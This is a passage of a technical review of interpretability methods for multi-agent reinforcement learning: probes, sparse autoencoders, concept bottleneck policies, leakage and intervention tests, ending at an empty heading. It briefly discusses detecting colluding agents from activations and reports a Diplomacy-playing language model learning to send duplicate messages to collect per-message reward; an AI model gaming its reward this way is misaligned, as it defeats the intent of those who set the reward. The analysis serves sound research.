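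These studies show that researchers can combine readings from individual agents into a useful alarm for a group, but they provide little evidence of a joint property. One could test for it by replacing one colluder's activations with those of a colluder from another run of the same scenario. Both agents would still be colluders, but they would never have communicated with each other. If the detector's score stayed the same, the score would not depend on the relation between the two agents. The same swap between honest agents would show how much of any change in the score comes from mixing two conversations.

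### Features found first and named afterwards

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started without a list of concepts. They trained a language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in ordinary language, make alliances and sometimes betray them. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations $x$ from a much longer list of features,

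$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and training keeps most features inactive on any given input. The features have no names at first. A language model proposes a name for each one after reading passages in which it is active.

Yan and colleagues ran the game transcripts through Gemma, a different model from the one that played, and used an existing autoencoder with 262,000 features to read Gemma's activations. The features therefore describe what the player wrote and can't show what the player's own network represented. They looked for features that became more or less active over the player's training and had a language model group the related ones.

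This revealed behaviour that probably nobody would have put on a list of concepts. The training gave a small reward for each message, and the player learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A search for repeated text confirmed both habits.

Names given to features after they are found need testing. Yan and colleagues asked language models which of two passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis such as "the player increasingly talks like Napoleon". The hypotheses significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 groups of features, but for only 9 of 20 single features. However, one passage in each pair came from a place where the feature was active, so this partly tests whether the name fits the feature. Results with human readers were mixed. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised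 their accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28.

The researchers also gave ten of the hypotheses to an untrained player as advice, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.65. They report $p = 0.006$ from ten games in each condition. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games in each condition would give a $p$ of about 0.05, and 0.006 would require 20. The advice may well help, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

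These features, too, concern one agent. The analysis of changes over training included only the trained player's output, not the other players' replies. Whether one player's offer to divide the map led to an agreement depends on what the other player answered and where both sent their armies afterwards.

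## Policies built to predict concepts before acting

With a concept bottleneck policy, the researcher chooses the names of the concepts before training starts. Yan and colleagues instead found features in a Diplomacy player's messages first, and a language model then proposed names for them.

The design comes from image classification. To grade arthritis from a knee scan, for instance, a concept bottleneck model first estimates the spacing of the joint and whether there are bone spurs, and then computes the severity from those estimates. Grupen adapted this to agents, first in the workshop paper with Grupen and colleagues and then at length in his dissertation. He splits the policy of agent $i$ into two functions,

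$$\hat c_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(a_i \mid \hat c_i).$$

The function $f_i$ turns the observation $o_i$ into a list of concept estimates $\hat c_i$, and $\pi_i^{\text{act}}$ turns the estimates into action probabilities. Both are neural networks without memory.

### Training on two losses

During training, the simulator supplies the true value $c_j$ of every concept, and the learning algorithm minimises

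$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat c_j).$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains the policy to get more reward. $L_j$ is the error of the $j$th estimate, measured by squared error if the concept is a quantity and by the log loss used for logistic probes if it is yes-or-no. $\lambda$ sets how much weight these errors get. Grupen deliberately kept concept errors out of the reward. Otherwise, a cook could get more reward by avoiding situations where its estimates are poor.

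His experiments use three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments: the cooking game, a two-team capture-the-flag game, and Clean Up, in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. He trained ten policies at each of nine values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 10, and compared them with policies that had the same layers but no concept loss.

Up to $\lambda = 0.5$, the concept policies matched the reward of the ordinary ones in every environment. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and at 5 and above it was zero everywhere except in the easiest kitchen. Grupen attributes the drop to the way the weights follow the combined gradient $\nabla L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \nabla L_C$, where $L_C$ is the sum of the concept errors. When $\lambda$ is large, the second term outweighs the first, and the policy stops improving at the game.

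So a policy can have a concept layer without losing reward, at least in these small grid worlds. But a match in reward at $\lambda = 0.01$ is not very impressive by itself, because the concept loss then has little influence and the concept estimates may be poor.

### Removing what a cook knows about its partner

The concept layer makes interventions much simpler because each concept has its own labelled place, whereas in an ordinary network the researcher first has to find a direction with a probe. Grupen replaces a concept estimate with a fixed value, such as 0, at every time step and compares the average reward with and without the replacement.

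He first used this to find out which cooks coordinate. In the kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, some pairs divided the work, while in others each cook worked through the whole recipe alone. When he replaced everything a cook estimated about its partner, the reward collapsed for a pair that divided the work but did not fall for a pair that worked separately.

Averaging the results of the same test over all the policies trained in one kitchen indicates how much coordination the floor plan requires. In a kitchen with an impassable divider, where each cook can reach only some of the ingredients, reward dropped to nearly zero for every policy. In two kitchens where passing items over the counter is efficient but optional, reward dropped a lot but not to zero.

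The test detects only coordination that relies on the partner's current state. Two cooks with fixed, complementary roles could divide the work without using their estimates of each other, and their results would look like those of cooks working independently. Grupen is careful to say only that the unaffected pairs are not *explicitly* coordinating.

He then took cooks that did coordinate and replaced their estimates about the partner one at a time. Reward dropped only when he replaced the estimate of the partner's orientation. This is odd, since one would expect the partner's position or held object to matter too.

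A fixed orientation might be an input the action layers had never received, and the cook might have malfunctioned for that reason alone. The orientation estimate consists of scores for the four directions. Grupen recorded which way each cook usually faced, took the average scores for its most common direction, and rearranged them to represent each of the other directions. A cook that carries tomatoes from the bottom counter to a pot on the right mostly faces south and east, so its partner's network has often received "south" but rarely "north". Reward fell with all four directions, so unfamiliar orientations can't be the main cause. But a familiar orientation can still be inconsistent with the other estimates, for example when the partner is standing at a counter to the north.

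Grupen also trained new policies without orientation on the list of concepts, and their reward then depended mainly on the estimate of whether the partner has a soup. He concludes that these agents tend to coordinate through a single, highly specialised signal, which would help explain why they do badly with unfamiliar partners.

That may be right, but the other estimates could substitute for each other, like the duplicate units in the earlier two-unit example. Replacing them in pairs would show whether orientation is the only signal.

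### Idle cooks, flag carriers and river cleaners

Replacing an agent's estimates about *itself* shows how much it contributes. Grupen tried this on three pairs of cooks. When both cooks were working, reward dropped sharply. When one of them never moved, replacing its estimates made no difference. In the third pair, only one cook was productive but the two shared a workspace. Reward dropped slightly but noticeably, presumably because an idle cook can still get in the way when it starts to behave differently.

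In the flag game, Grupen ran the interventions repeatedly during training. The red team was losing at checkpoint 45 but had found a way to win by checkpoint 55. At that point, one red agent did worse only without its estimates of its own orientation, one blue agent's orientation and the red flag's position. The other red agent did worse without its estimates of any agent's orientation or either flag's position. Grupen inferred that the first agent was defending its base against one attacker while the second went to capture the blue flag. A recorded game showed exactly these roles. The prediction was specific, but it concerned only one turning point in one training run.

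In Clean Up, Grupen replaced each agent's concepts one at a time and recorded how every agent's reward changed. He then used the lasso to predict each intervention's outcomes from those of all the others, and drew a link between two interventions if the weight between them was not zero.

The rewards of agents 1 and 2 were correlated under intervention because agent 1 ran into agent 2 without either of two concepts, the position of the nearest pollution and the orientation of agent 4. Agent 4 was cleaning the river, and agent 1 apparently used both concepts to decide when to run to the patch where apples would appear. The graph contained a strong link between these two concepts. It contained no links between the concepts that agents 1 and 2 had about each other, although their correlated rewards had suggested that they were coordinating.

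A link in the graph means only that two interventions have similar outcomes, as Grupen's own toy example shows. Two agents each pull a lever, and each earns 1 point for choosing the right one. If both choose correctly, agent 1 then chooses between two doors, one of which is worth another point. Suppose that removing a concept makes the agent choose at random. Without its concept of the right door, agent 1 earns 1.5 points on average. It also averages 1.5 if agent 2 loses its concept of the right lever, because half the time the game then ends before the doors. The method links these two concepts, and Grupen takes the link to mean that agent 1's choice of door relies on agent 2's lever. With ten doors instead of two, the averages would be much less similar, at 1.1 and 1.5, even though the rules connecting the two agents would be the same.

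### What else an estimate can carry

All these interventions rely on each estimate containing information only about its own concept, which training doesn't guarantee. When an estimate also carries other information, this is called concept leakage. Suppose a cook's partner holds a dish, and the state of the soup is not on the list of concepts. The network estimates the probability that the partner holds a dish as 0.95 when the soup is ready and 0.90 when it isn't. Both are good estimates, with log losses of about 0.05 and 0.11, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the less confident one adds only about 0.005 to the total loss. But the layers that choose the action can distinguish 0.95 from 0.90, so they can respond to whether the soup is ready.

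Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way such models are trained. The concept loss makes a unit $Z_j$ carry all the available information about its concept $C_j$, but it doesn't keep anything out. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input $X$ and still predict its concept perfectly. A true bottleneck would also need

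$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0,$$

meaning that once the concept's value is known, the unit reveals nothing more about the input.

Leakage would undermine some of Grupen's results. He takes the matching rewards as evidence that the list of concepts was sufficient for the task, but information missing from the list may have passed through the estimates. Leakage could also explain why orientation seemed so important. Its four scores can carry more extra information than a single yes-or-no estimate, and replacing them removes whatever they carry.

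Grupen tested for leakage in one experiment by stopping the reward loss from changing $f_i$. This meant $f_i$ learned only from the concept labels, so training did not push it to encode other information useful for acting. In the basic kitchen, this version received about as much reward as the usual one. That is fairly reassuring, although some information can still leak by accident, for instance if estimates are more confident near the pot.

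Grupen's main test used trained agents in Clean Up and replaced all of an agent's concept estimates with the true values from the simulator at every time step. If the action layers had been relying heavily on leaked information, reward should have fallen a lot. It fell only slightly, so he concludes that some information leaks but the agents mostly estimate the concepts faithfully.

Replacing the estimates with the true values removes leaked information, which lowers reward, but it also corrects every wrong estimate, which should raise reward. If leaked information added 20 points to an agent's reward and its wrong estimates took away 15, the test would show a loss of only 5. The true values may also give an agent information it could not observe, such as where the nearest pollution is when none is in view. Grupen also ran the test in Clean Up, whereas the puzzling result about orientation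 comes from the kitchen.

A more direct test would fit two probes to predict something that isn't on the concept list, such as the state of the soup, one from the concept estimates and the other from the true concept values. If the probe on the estimates did better, the estimates would have to contain information that the true values don't.

Almudévar and colleagues propose to prevent leakage during training. For a yes-or-no concept, their method adds a penalty that is in effect

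$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2, \qquad t(1) = 3,\quad t(0) = -3,$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. Each unit should equal 3 whenever its concept is true and −3 whenever it is false, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.90 in the soup example would now be costly. The method also makes interventions better defined. In a standard concept bottleneck, a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite value of the unit, so researchers typically substitute the 95th percentile of its recorded values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". With the penalty, they can simply use 3 and −3.

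Almudévar and colleagues developed this method for supervised prediction, and it would be harder to apply to a cook with a limited view. If the cook's observation leaves an even chance that its partner holds a dish, the value that minimises the penalty is 0, whether or not the partner holds one. The unit must then vary with the observation even when the concept doesn't. This variation reflects ordinary uncertainty, which a good policy should take into account, but the penalty treats it like leakage.

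### Hard and soft models in a game of tag

Another response to an incomplete list of concepts is to give the missing information a channel of its own. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, does this with a residual layer. If $x$ is the network's internal summary of what the agent has observed, the action layers receive both the concept estimates $c(x)$ and a list of unlabelled numbers $r(x)$:

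$$\pi(a \mid o) = \pi^{(2)}\big([\,c(x),\, r(x)\,]\big).$$

A "hard" model has no residual layer, so its actions depend on the concept estimates alone. A "soft" model has one.

The residual layer could also carry the concepts, and the action layers could then work without using the labelled estimates. The researchers therefore apply whitening, a transformation that makes the numbers in the two layers uncorrelated with one another. They apply it only partially because full whitening tends to destabilise training.

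Even full whitening would remove only linear correlations, so the residual could still encode a concept. Suppose an opponent is equally often to the left, straight ahead or to the right, and a residual unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 respectively. The concept "the opponent is straight ahead" has zero correlation with this unit, yet the unit determines it completely. If someone overwrote the concept, the action layers could still recover its original value from the residual.

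The test was a game of tag in which attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. An agent removes an opponent from play by tagging it at close range while facing it. Only the defenders learned. The attackers followed one of three scripts: approach along the left side, approach along the right side, or act at random. The defenders observed every agent's position, velocity and orientation, and their network had a recurrent memory.

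The five concepts were whether an opponent is within tagging range, which script the attackers are following, which attacker to pursue, and the relative angle and distance of each attacker. The hard models had all five, and the soft models had only the first three. The table gives the defenders' win rates. "Corrected" means that a program replaced wrong estimates with the true values at every time step.

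| | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

In simulation, the hard models won far more often than the policies without concepts. Each model had only two training runs, with 100 test episodes per run, but the hard model's two runs gave almost the same result. The soft model's two runs gave different results. In the two-against-two game their standard deviation was 0.35, so one run must have done about as well as the hard model and the other much worse.

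The hard and soft models differ in both the residual layer and the list of concepts, and a further experiment helps separate the two effects. A hard model with only the soft model's three concepts won 23% of its two-against-two games. Adding the residual layer raised this to 51%, so the layer partly made up for the missing concepts. A hard model with only the relative angles and distances won 80%, nearly as many as with all five concepts.

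That result makes the hard models' success look less mysterious. The observations already contain every agent's position and orientation, so a programmer could calculate the relative angles and distances and feed them to an ordinary policy. The study didn't test such a policy, but if it also won 80% of its games, the benefit would come from convenient inputs rather than from predicting concepts.

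The tag game also shows that values of $\lambda$ can't be compared across studies. Its concept loss had a coefficient of 10, a value at which Grupen's agents had stopped earning reward. The two studies use different losses on different scales, so anyone who builds such a policy has to search for a suitable value again.

### Correcting the concepts on real robots

The researchers then ran the two-against-two policies on small wheeled robots without further training. The robots moved and turned differently from the simulated ones, and many concept estimates became much less accurate. The hard model's estimate of the attackers' script was wrong 53% of the time, up from 7% in simulation, and its choice of attacker to pursue was wrong 92% of the time, up from 20%.

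Correcting the estimates raised the hard model's wins from 5 in 20 episodes to 19 in 20, the only statistically significant improvement from corrections in the study. This is good evidence that the action layers still worked on the robots and that the problem was in the layers that estimate the concepts. Researchers could not locate a failure this way in an ordinary policy network.

The policy without concepts won 7 of its 20 episodes, slightly more than the uncorrected hard model. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever its opponents did. The performance of such a policy drops little when the opponents start to move differently.

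Corrections didn't help the soft model, which went from 2 wins to none. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that its residual layer carried errors that nobody could correct. This is plausible, but the soft model also lacked the angle and distance concepts, which seem to matter most. The hard model won 16 of 20 episodes when the researchers corrected only those two concepts, and 4 when they corrected only the other three. So the soft model might have failed even without a residual layer, because it lacked angle and distance.

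The paper says a human expert could make corrections at run time. In the experiment, a program supplied them at every step, including the attackers' script, which was available because the researchers had written it. A person might notice that the attackers are coming from the left and enter that, but could hardly keep typing in the relative angles of moving robots.

Other interventions in the tag game tested whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Forcing the estimate of the attackers' script to "left" or "right" made the defenders move to the corresponding side. Forcing "an opponent is in range" to be true made them try to tag much more often. Giving both defenders the same target lowered their win rate. These results are stronger than a drop in reward, because each change in behaviour is what one would expect from the concept's name.

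### Concepts without labels

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do not use a list of labelled concepts. They build on value decomposition, in which each agent's network estimates the value of every action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, a mixing network combines the agents' values into a value for the whole team.

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put 16 "cooperation concepts" into the mixing network. Each concept has a probability $p_k$ of being active, computed from the full state, and this probability blends two different combinations of the agents' values:

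$$\hat Q_k = p_k\, Q_k^{+} + (1 - p_k)\, Q_k^{-}, \qquad Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat Q_k + b(s).$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ and the term $b(s)$ also depend on the state. The only training signal is the error in predicting the team's return, so training does not push any concept to match a human idea.

Ge and colleagues report that, in battles modelled on StarCraft, the method's average win rates were nearly 20% above those of earlier methods on the hardest maps. The evidence that people can understand the concepts is much weaker. It consists of a heatmap for one randomly chosen concept, in which an agent's contribution turned negative around the time the agent died, and a plot in which the internal representations of three concepts form separate clusters.

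Ge and colleagues also describe how an expert who learns that a concept is active could correct its probability from 0.1 to 1. They report no results from doing this, and it is hard to see how an expert could know the true value of a concept that nobody has defined. The correction also would not change how a trained team plays, because the agents choose actions from their own values, which the mixing network combines only during training. The concepts may help explain how the team's value is divided among the agents, but the policy doesn't use them to choose actions.

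### Naming the concepts afterwards

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, place learned concepts inside each agent, between its memory and its action values. An agent has 16 concept slots. From the memory $h$, the network computes two vectors for each slot, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to an estimated probability $p_k$:

$$c_k = p_k\, c_k^{+}(h) + (1 - p_k)\, c_k^{-}(h).$$

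The action values depend on a weighted sum of these vectors. The weights come from a summary of all the agents' concepts, and training pushes this summary to contain enough information to reconstruct the full state. A decoder must also be able to reconstruct each agent's observation from that agent's concepts. Agents receive a bonus in situations where their next concepts are hard to predict, which encourages them to explore.

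The concept layer is hardly a bottleneck. Each slot holds a vector of 16 numbers, so the layer has 256 numbers, while the memory it draws on has 64. Both vectors also depend on the memory, so a slot can carry a lot of information about the situation even when $p_k$ is exactly 0 or 1.

The method won more than 90% of its battles on one of the hardest StarCraft maps. In a foraging game, its returns stayed about the same when the researchers cut the agents' viewing distance from 8 tiles to 2, while those of a competing method fell. However, the equations compute an agent's values from the concepts of the whole team. If the agents share these concepts during play, they have access to what their teammates see, and that alone could explain why their returns stayed steady.

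To name the slots, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each one affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the entries for the first enemy. They then matched each part to a different slot, choosing the matching with the largest total effect. For a battle of three units against five, this named 11 of the 16 slots.

They tested the named slots by fixing $p_k$ at 0 or 1 throughout a battle. The unmodified team won every time.

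| Part of the observation matched to the slot | Win rate, concept always absent | Win rate, concept always present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Movement | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
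| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each figure comes from only ten battles, so 0.90 means one defeat. Even so, some slots clearly matter a great deal. Although the study is about cooperation, the slots matched to teammates matter least, perhaps because the agents in this battle need to watch their enemies more.

The table doesn't show that the names are right. The matching procedure has to give each of the 11 parts of the observation its own slot, so it would have produced 11 names even if every slot had mixed everything together. One would also expect the win rate to drop after damage to any important part of the network. If the second slot in the table for enemies is about enemy 1, holding it constant should make the agents misjudge that enemy specifically, for example by failing to retreat from it.

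Sun and colleagues come closer to testing whether a slot's name matches what it represents by tracking one agent's "enemy 1" slot through a whole battle. The slot's activation fell as the enemy moved away, rose when it came back, and dropped sharply when it died. Ideally, there would be similar evidence for every slot, from many battles, with the other enemies as a comparison.

A Go-playing agent in *Prism* (2026) is another example of why a drop in wins is hard to interpret. The agent assigns each position to a concept and uses that concept to choose its move. *Prism* tested one concept at a time by making the agent play a random legal move whenever that concept was active. Disabling a concept active in 15.4% of positions reduced the win rate against a standard Go program from 100% to 51.8%. Disabling any of three others lowered the win rate by 7 to 9 points, and disabling any of the remaining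 60 lowered it by less than 5. But random moves in 15% of positions would hurt almost any player, so the result shows that the agent needs good moves in those positions but doesn't show what the positions have in common.

### When a concept is understandable

A learned concept has no labelling function to check estimates against. Separate clusters in a plot show that the network treats some situations differently from others, and a link to part of the observation shows roughly where the information comes from. The label "Enemy 1" is therefore closer to the name of an input than to a concept, because it doesn't specify whether the slot responds to that enemy's distance, its health or the danger it poses.

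A learned concept's name would be justified if a rule, such as "enemy 1 is alive and close enough to attack", predicted the slot's activation in new battles and with new teammates. Changing the slot should also change behaviour in the way the rule implies, as forcing "in range" did in the tag game. Another test is whether people predict an agent's next move better when they are given the concept's value. This test is useful even when the name seems obvious, because some plausible names made human readers less accurate in the Diplomacy study.

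Even when concepts are labeled, a person may know exactly what "my partner faces south" means and not know why a cook's soup-making depends on it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks for single agents, calls studies with people the most pressing need in this area. It also points out that most such work assumes concepts that are easy to perceive and sit side by side in one layer. Many concepts that people use to describe teamwork don't fit that assumption. For example, "we are dividing the work" depends on what both cooks are carrying, where they are going and how long they have been doing it, and none of the policies described here provides for concepts built from other concepts.

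## How reading concepts out compares with building them in

A researcher who thinks of a new concept after training, such as "we are dividing the work", can label it in existing recordings and fit a probe without changing the policy. Adding the concept to a bottleneck policy would require retraining the policy. The table compares the two approaches on this and five other points.

| | Concept regression | Concept bottleneck policy |
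|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the decision | Unknown until someone intervenes on the activations | Every action depends on the concept layer, but its values may carry other information |
| Effect on performance | None | Little or none with a good concept list and a suitable concept loss, severe otherwise |
| Labels during training | None, though the probe needs them afterwards | Needed, at every time step in the basic method |
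| A concept thought of later | Fit another probe | Train again |
| Use on an existing model | Yes, with access to its activations | Only by training new layers or a new policy |
| Correction while the agent runs | Possible by editing activations, with uncertain side effects | Overwrite the estimate |

### The case for leaving the policy alone

Poupart and colleagues argue for methods that explain a trained network directly, without changing its design or extracting a simpler model from it. These methods work on existing agents, including ones that are impractical to redesign, and can be applied during or after training. Poupart and colleagues think that methods that build concepts in are hard to scale to many agents or to large pretrained models, and that rigid designs often reduce performance and miss behaviour that emerges from the agents' interactions.

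The paper's claim about existing models is clearly right. McGrath and colleagues tested more than 200 concepts on AlphaZero, and testing another would have required only more regressions. The paper's claims about performance and emergent behaviour are weaker, since it reports no experiments of its own. Grupen's bottleneck policies earned as much reward as ordinary ones when the concept loss was small enough, and they revealed idle cooks and divisions of labour that nobody had designed.

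It is harder to judge how the two approaches compare as the number of players grows. In the tag game, the hard model's concept layer grew manageably, from 13 units with two players on each side to 28 with five, because each extra opponent added five units. Concepts about pairs of opponents, such as "these two are attacking together", would multiply faster, and someone would have to label them all. Probes for those concepts have the same problem, but a researcher can choose to fit just a few.

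Poupart and colleagues also admit that post-hoc methods can create illusions of understanding, and that researchers have no true explanations to check them against.

### The case for building concepts in

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers uses such as bail and parole, where an "explanation" is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It can't be completely faithful, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. Anyone looking for a fault also has to check two models instead of one.

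Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may have used only those.

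The argument about imperfect copies applies to the regression that predicted AlphaZero's value output from a list of concepts, but not directly to a probe, which doesn't imitate a policy's decisions. The COMPAS problem affects both. For example, a probe for "my partner holds a dish" may succeed by detecting that the soup is ready.

Bottleneck policies also fall short of what Rudin recommends. For predicting arrests, Rudin prefers a list of three if-then rules that anyone can follow from start to finish. Nobody can follow a decision through Grupen's policies this way, because they have neural networks before and after the concept layer.

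Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful features. This is plausible for a kitchen described by positions and held objects. However, building concepts in requires knowing which features matter, and researchers often study self-play agents to find that out.

Grupen and colleagues claim that the interventions they use on bottleneck policies are infeasible with standard architectures. This is too strong, since edits along a probe's weights did redirect an ordinary network in the Sokoban studies. But success varied so much between the two studies that intervening on an ordinary policy looks much less dependable than intervening on a bottleneck policy.

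### What passing through the layer guarantees

In a hard bottleneck policy, two observations that produce the same concept estimates also produce the same action probabilities. This holds because the observation affects the action only through those estimates, so it would be true whatever names the researcher gave the units.

For example, suppose that the layer before the bottleneck has two activations, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and that the concept layer computes

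$$v_1 = u_1 + u_2, \qquad v_2 = u_1 - u_2.$$

The researcher calls $v_1$ "my partner holds a dish" and $v_2$ "the soup is ready". The next layer can recover $u_1 = (v_1+v_2)/2$ and $u_2 = (v_1-v_2)/2$, and then do anything an ordinary network could do. The names are therefore meaningless, even though every action depends on the two named units.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that this can happen in practice. They studied image classifiers with a concept layer added after training. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, the classifiers could still reach competitive accuracy. As in the example, if the activations vary in only $m$ directions, $m$ random combinations are generally enough to reconstruct them. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a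 bottleneck made of linear layers turns into a plain linear classifier on the original activations and the choice of concepts hardly matters.

Training on concept labels rules out random units, because their estimates would be wrong. It still permits leakage, and problems with the labels can also make the estimates wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that the labelled examples may come from a different kind of data, or that an automatic labeller may make the same mistake consistently, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. Consistent errors don't cancel out the way random ones tend to. If a labeller reported a dish whenever the partner stood near the dispenser, the cook's concept layer would learn to detect the dispenser.

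They check for the first problem by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of data apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept estimates may be unreliable on the new data. A researcher could use the same check before applying an old probe to a cook with a new partner.

### The cost of labels

The tag-game policies trained for 10 million time steps, with the true concept values available throughout. A simulator can supply these values automatically, but a human would have to label them by hand. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) cut the number of labels to at most 500 in three single-agent environments and at most 5,000 in two others, without losing reward.

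Their method alternates between training the concept layers on labelled states and training the action layers from reward while the concept layers stay fixed. Fixing the concept layers keeps reward from adding to leakage, as in Grupen's experiment. The method collects new states from the current policy each time, because a better policy reaches states that an earlier one never reaches. It skips states at random to avoid near-duplicates, and requests labels where several separately trained concept networks disagree most.

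Regression does not necessarily need fewer labels, as Pálsson and Björnsson's million chess positions show, but the labels can come later.

### Corrections that help and corrections that don't

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections on the knee scans mentioned earlier. Their model estimated ten concepts and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. Replacing two of the ten estimates with their true values reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

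In a version with a very small weight on the concept loss, supplying the true concept values made the grade slightly less accurate. The model's estimates matched the labels less well, and its later layers had learned to work with those estimates. In policies, a small weight on the concept loss protects reward, as Grupen found, but it may also produce an agent that can't use corrections.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to correct concepts in an already trained network, using a small set of labelled examples. On chest X-rays, networks fine-tuned for this purpose responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. This is the best evidence that the post-hoc approach can compete on correction, but part of that approach's appeal is that it leaves the network unchanged, and fine-tuning does not. An agent with memory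 would also be harder to correct than an image classifier, because the uncorrected information could return at the next time step.

### The missing comparison

None of this shows whether reading concepts out or building them in recovers them better from agents doing the same task. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports concept errors for its hard and soft models but not for its baseline without concepts. The researchers could have fitted probes to the baseline's activations, but they compared only win rates. No study seems to have both probed an ordinary multi-agent policy and trained a bottleneck policy on the same task and concepts.

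Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches on images. The table shows the errors of a bottleneck model trained jointly on concepts and task, and those of an ordinary network with linear probes.

| | Bottleneck model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, error in concepts | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Knee scans, error in severity | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Birds, share of concepts wrong | 3% | 9% |
| Birds, share of species wrong | 20% | 17.5% |

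The bottleneck's concept estimates were clearly better than the probes', with little or no loss of performance on the main task. But the comparison favours the bottleneck, because a whole network learned to predict the concepts, whereas each probe was only a weighted sum of activations learned for another purpose.

More accurate concepts also don't necessarily give a better explanation. Koh and colleagues trained one concept network without the severity task, and its concept error was 0.53, as low as any. Running that network beside an ordinary classifier could give accurate concepts but no information about how the classifier makes its predictions. The probe's higher error may correctly show that the ordinary network doesn't represent some of these concepts clearly.

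### How to run it in a kitchen

A fair test would use a kitchen with a limited view and train at least three kinds of policy, with perhaps ten runs of each. The first would be an ordinary policy with memory, and the second would have a hard bottleneck and the same memory. The third would have the concept loss but no bottleneck, so its actions could also use other information. Koh and colleagues' version of this third design had the lowest error in classifying birds, at 16.2%. The researcher would leave a few concepts out of training to stand in for concepts thought of later.

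All the policies would then process the same recorded episodes, each from the beginning. Linear probes trained on equal numbers of labels would show how easily each concept can be decoded from each policy, including the concepts left off the list. The probes should be tested on whole episodes with partners that were absent from the probes' training data. A separate network trained only to predict concepts from the history would estimate the best possible score.

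To compare faithfulness, the researcher needs a standard that favours neither approach. One option is to create pairs of histories that differ only in whether the partner picks up a dish while the cook can see it. Let $p_0$ be the cook's action probabilities without the dish and $p_1$ those with it. The researcher then takes the history without the dish, edits the cook's concept to "my partner holds a dish", and records the new probabilities $p_{\text{edit}}$. A suitable score is

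$$F = 1 - \frac{D(p_{\text{edit}},\, p_1)}{D(p_0,\, p_1)},$$

where $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the edit has the same effect as the real event, $F = 1$. If it has no effect, $F = 0$, and if it pushes the cook further away from its real response, $F$ is negative. Suppose the cook chooses between "interact" and waiting, and that the dish raises the probability of "interact" from 0.2 to 0.8. An edit that raises it to 0.65 scores $1 - 0.15/0.6 = 0.75$.

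In the bottleneck policy, the edit overwrites the concept estimate. In the other two policies, it shifts the activations along the probe's weights, and the size of the shift is chosen on separate episodes. Pairs in which the dish hardly affects the cook should be left out, because $D(p_0, p_1)$ would be close to zero. Leakage would tend to lower the bottleneck's score, because the real event would change both the named concept and the leaked information.

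Finally, the cooks would play with familiar and unfamiliar partners, with and without corrections. If the corrected ordinary policy scored about as well as the corrected bottleneck policy, there would be little reason to label concepts throughout training, unless the bottleneck policy also adapted better to new partners.

### Distilling a trained policy

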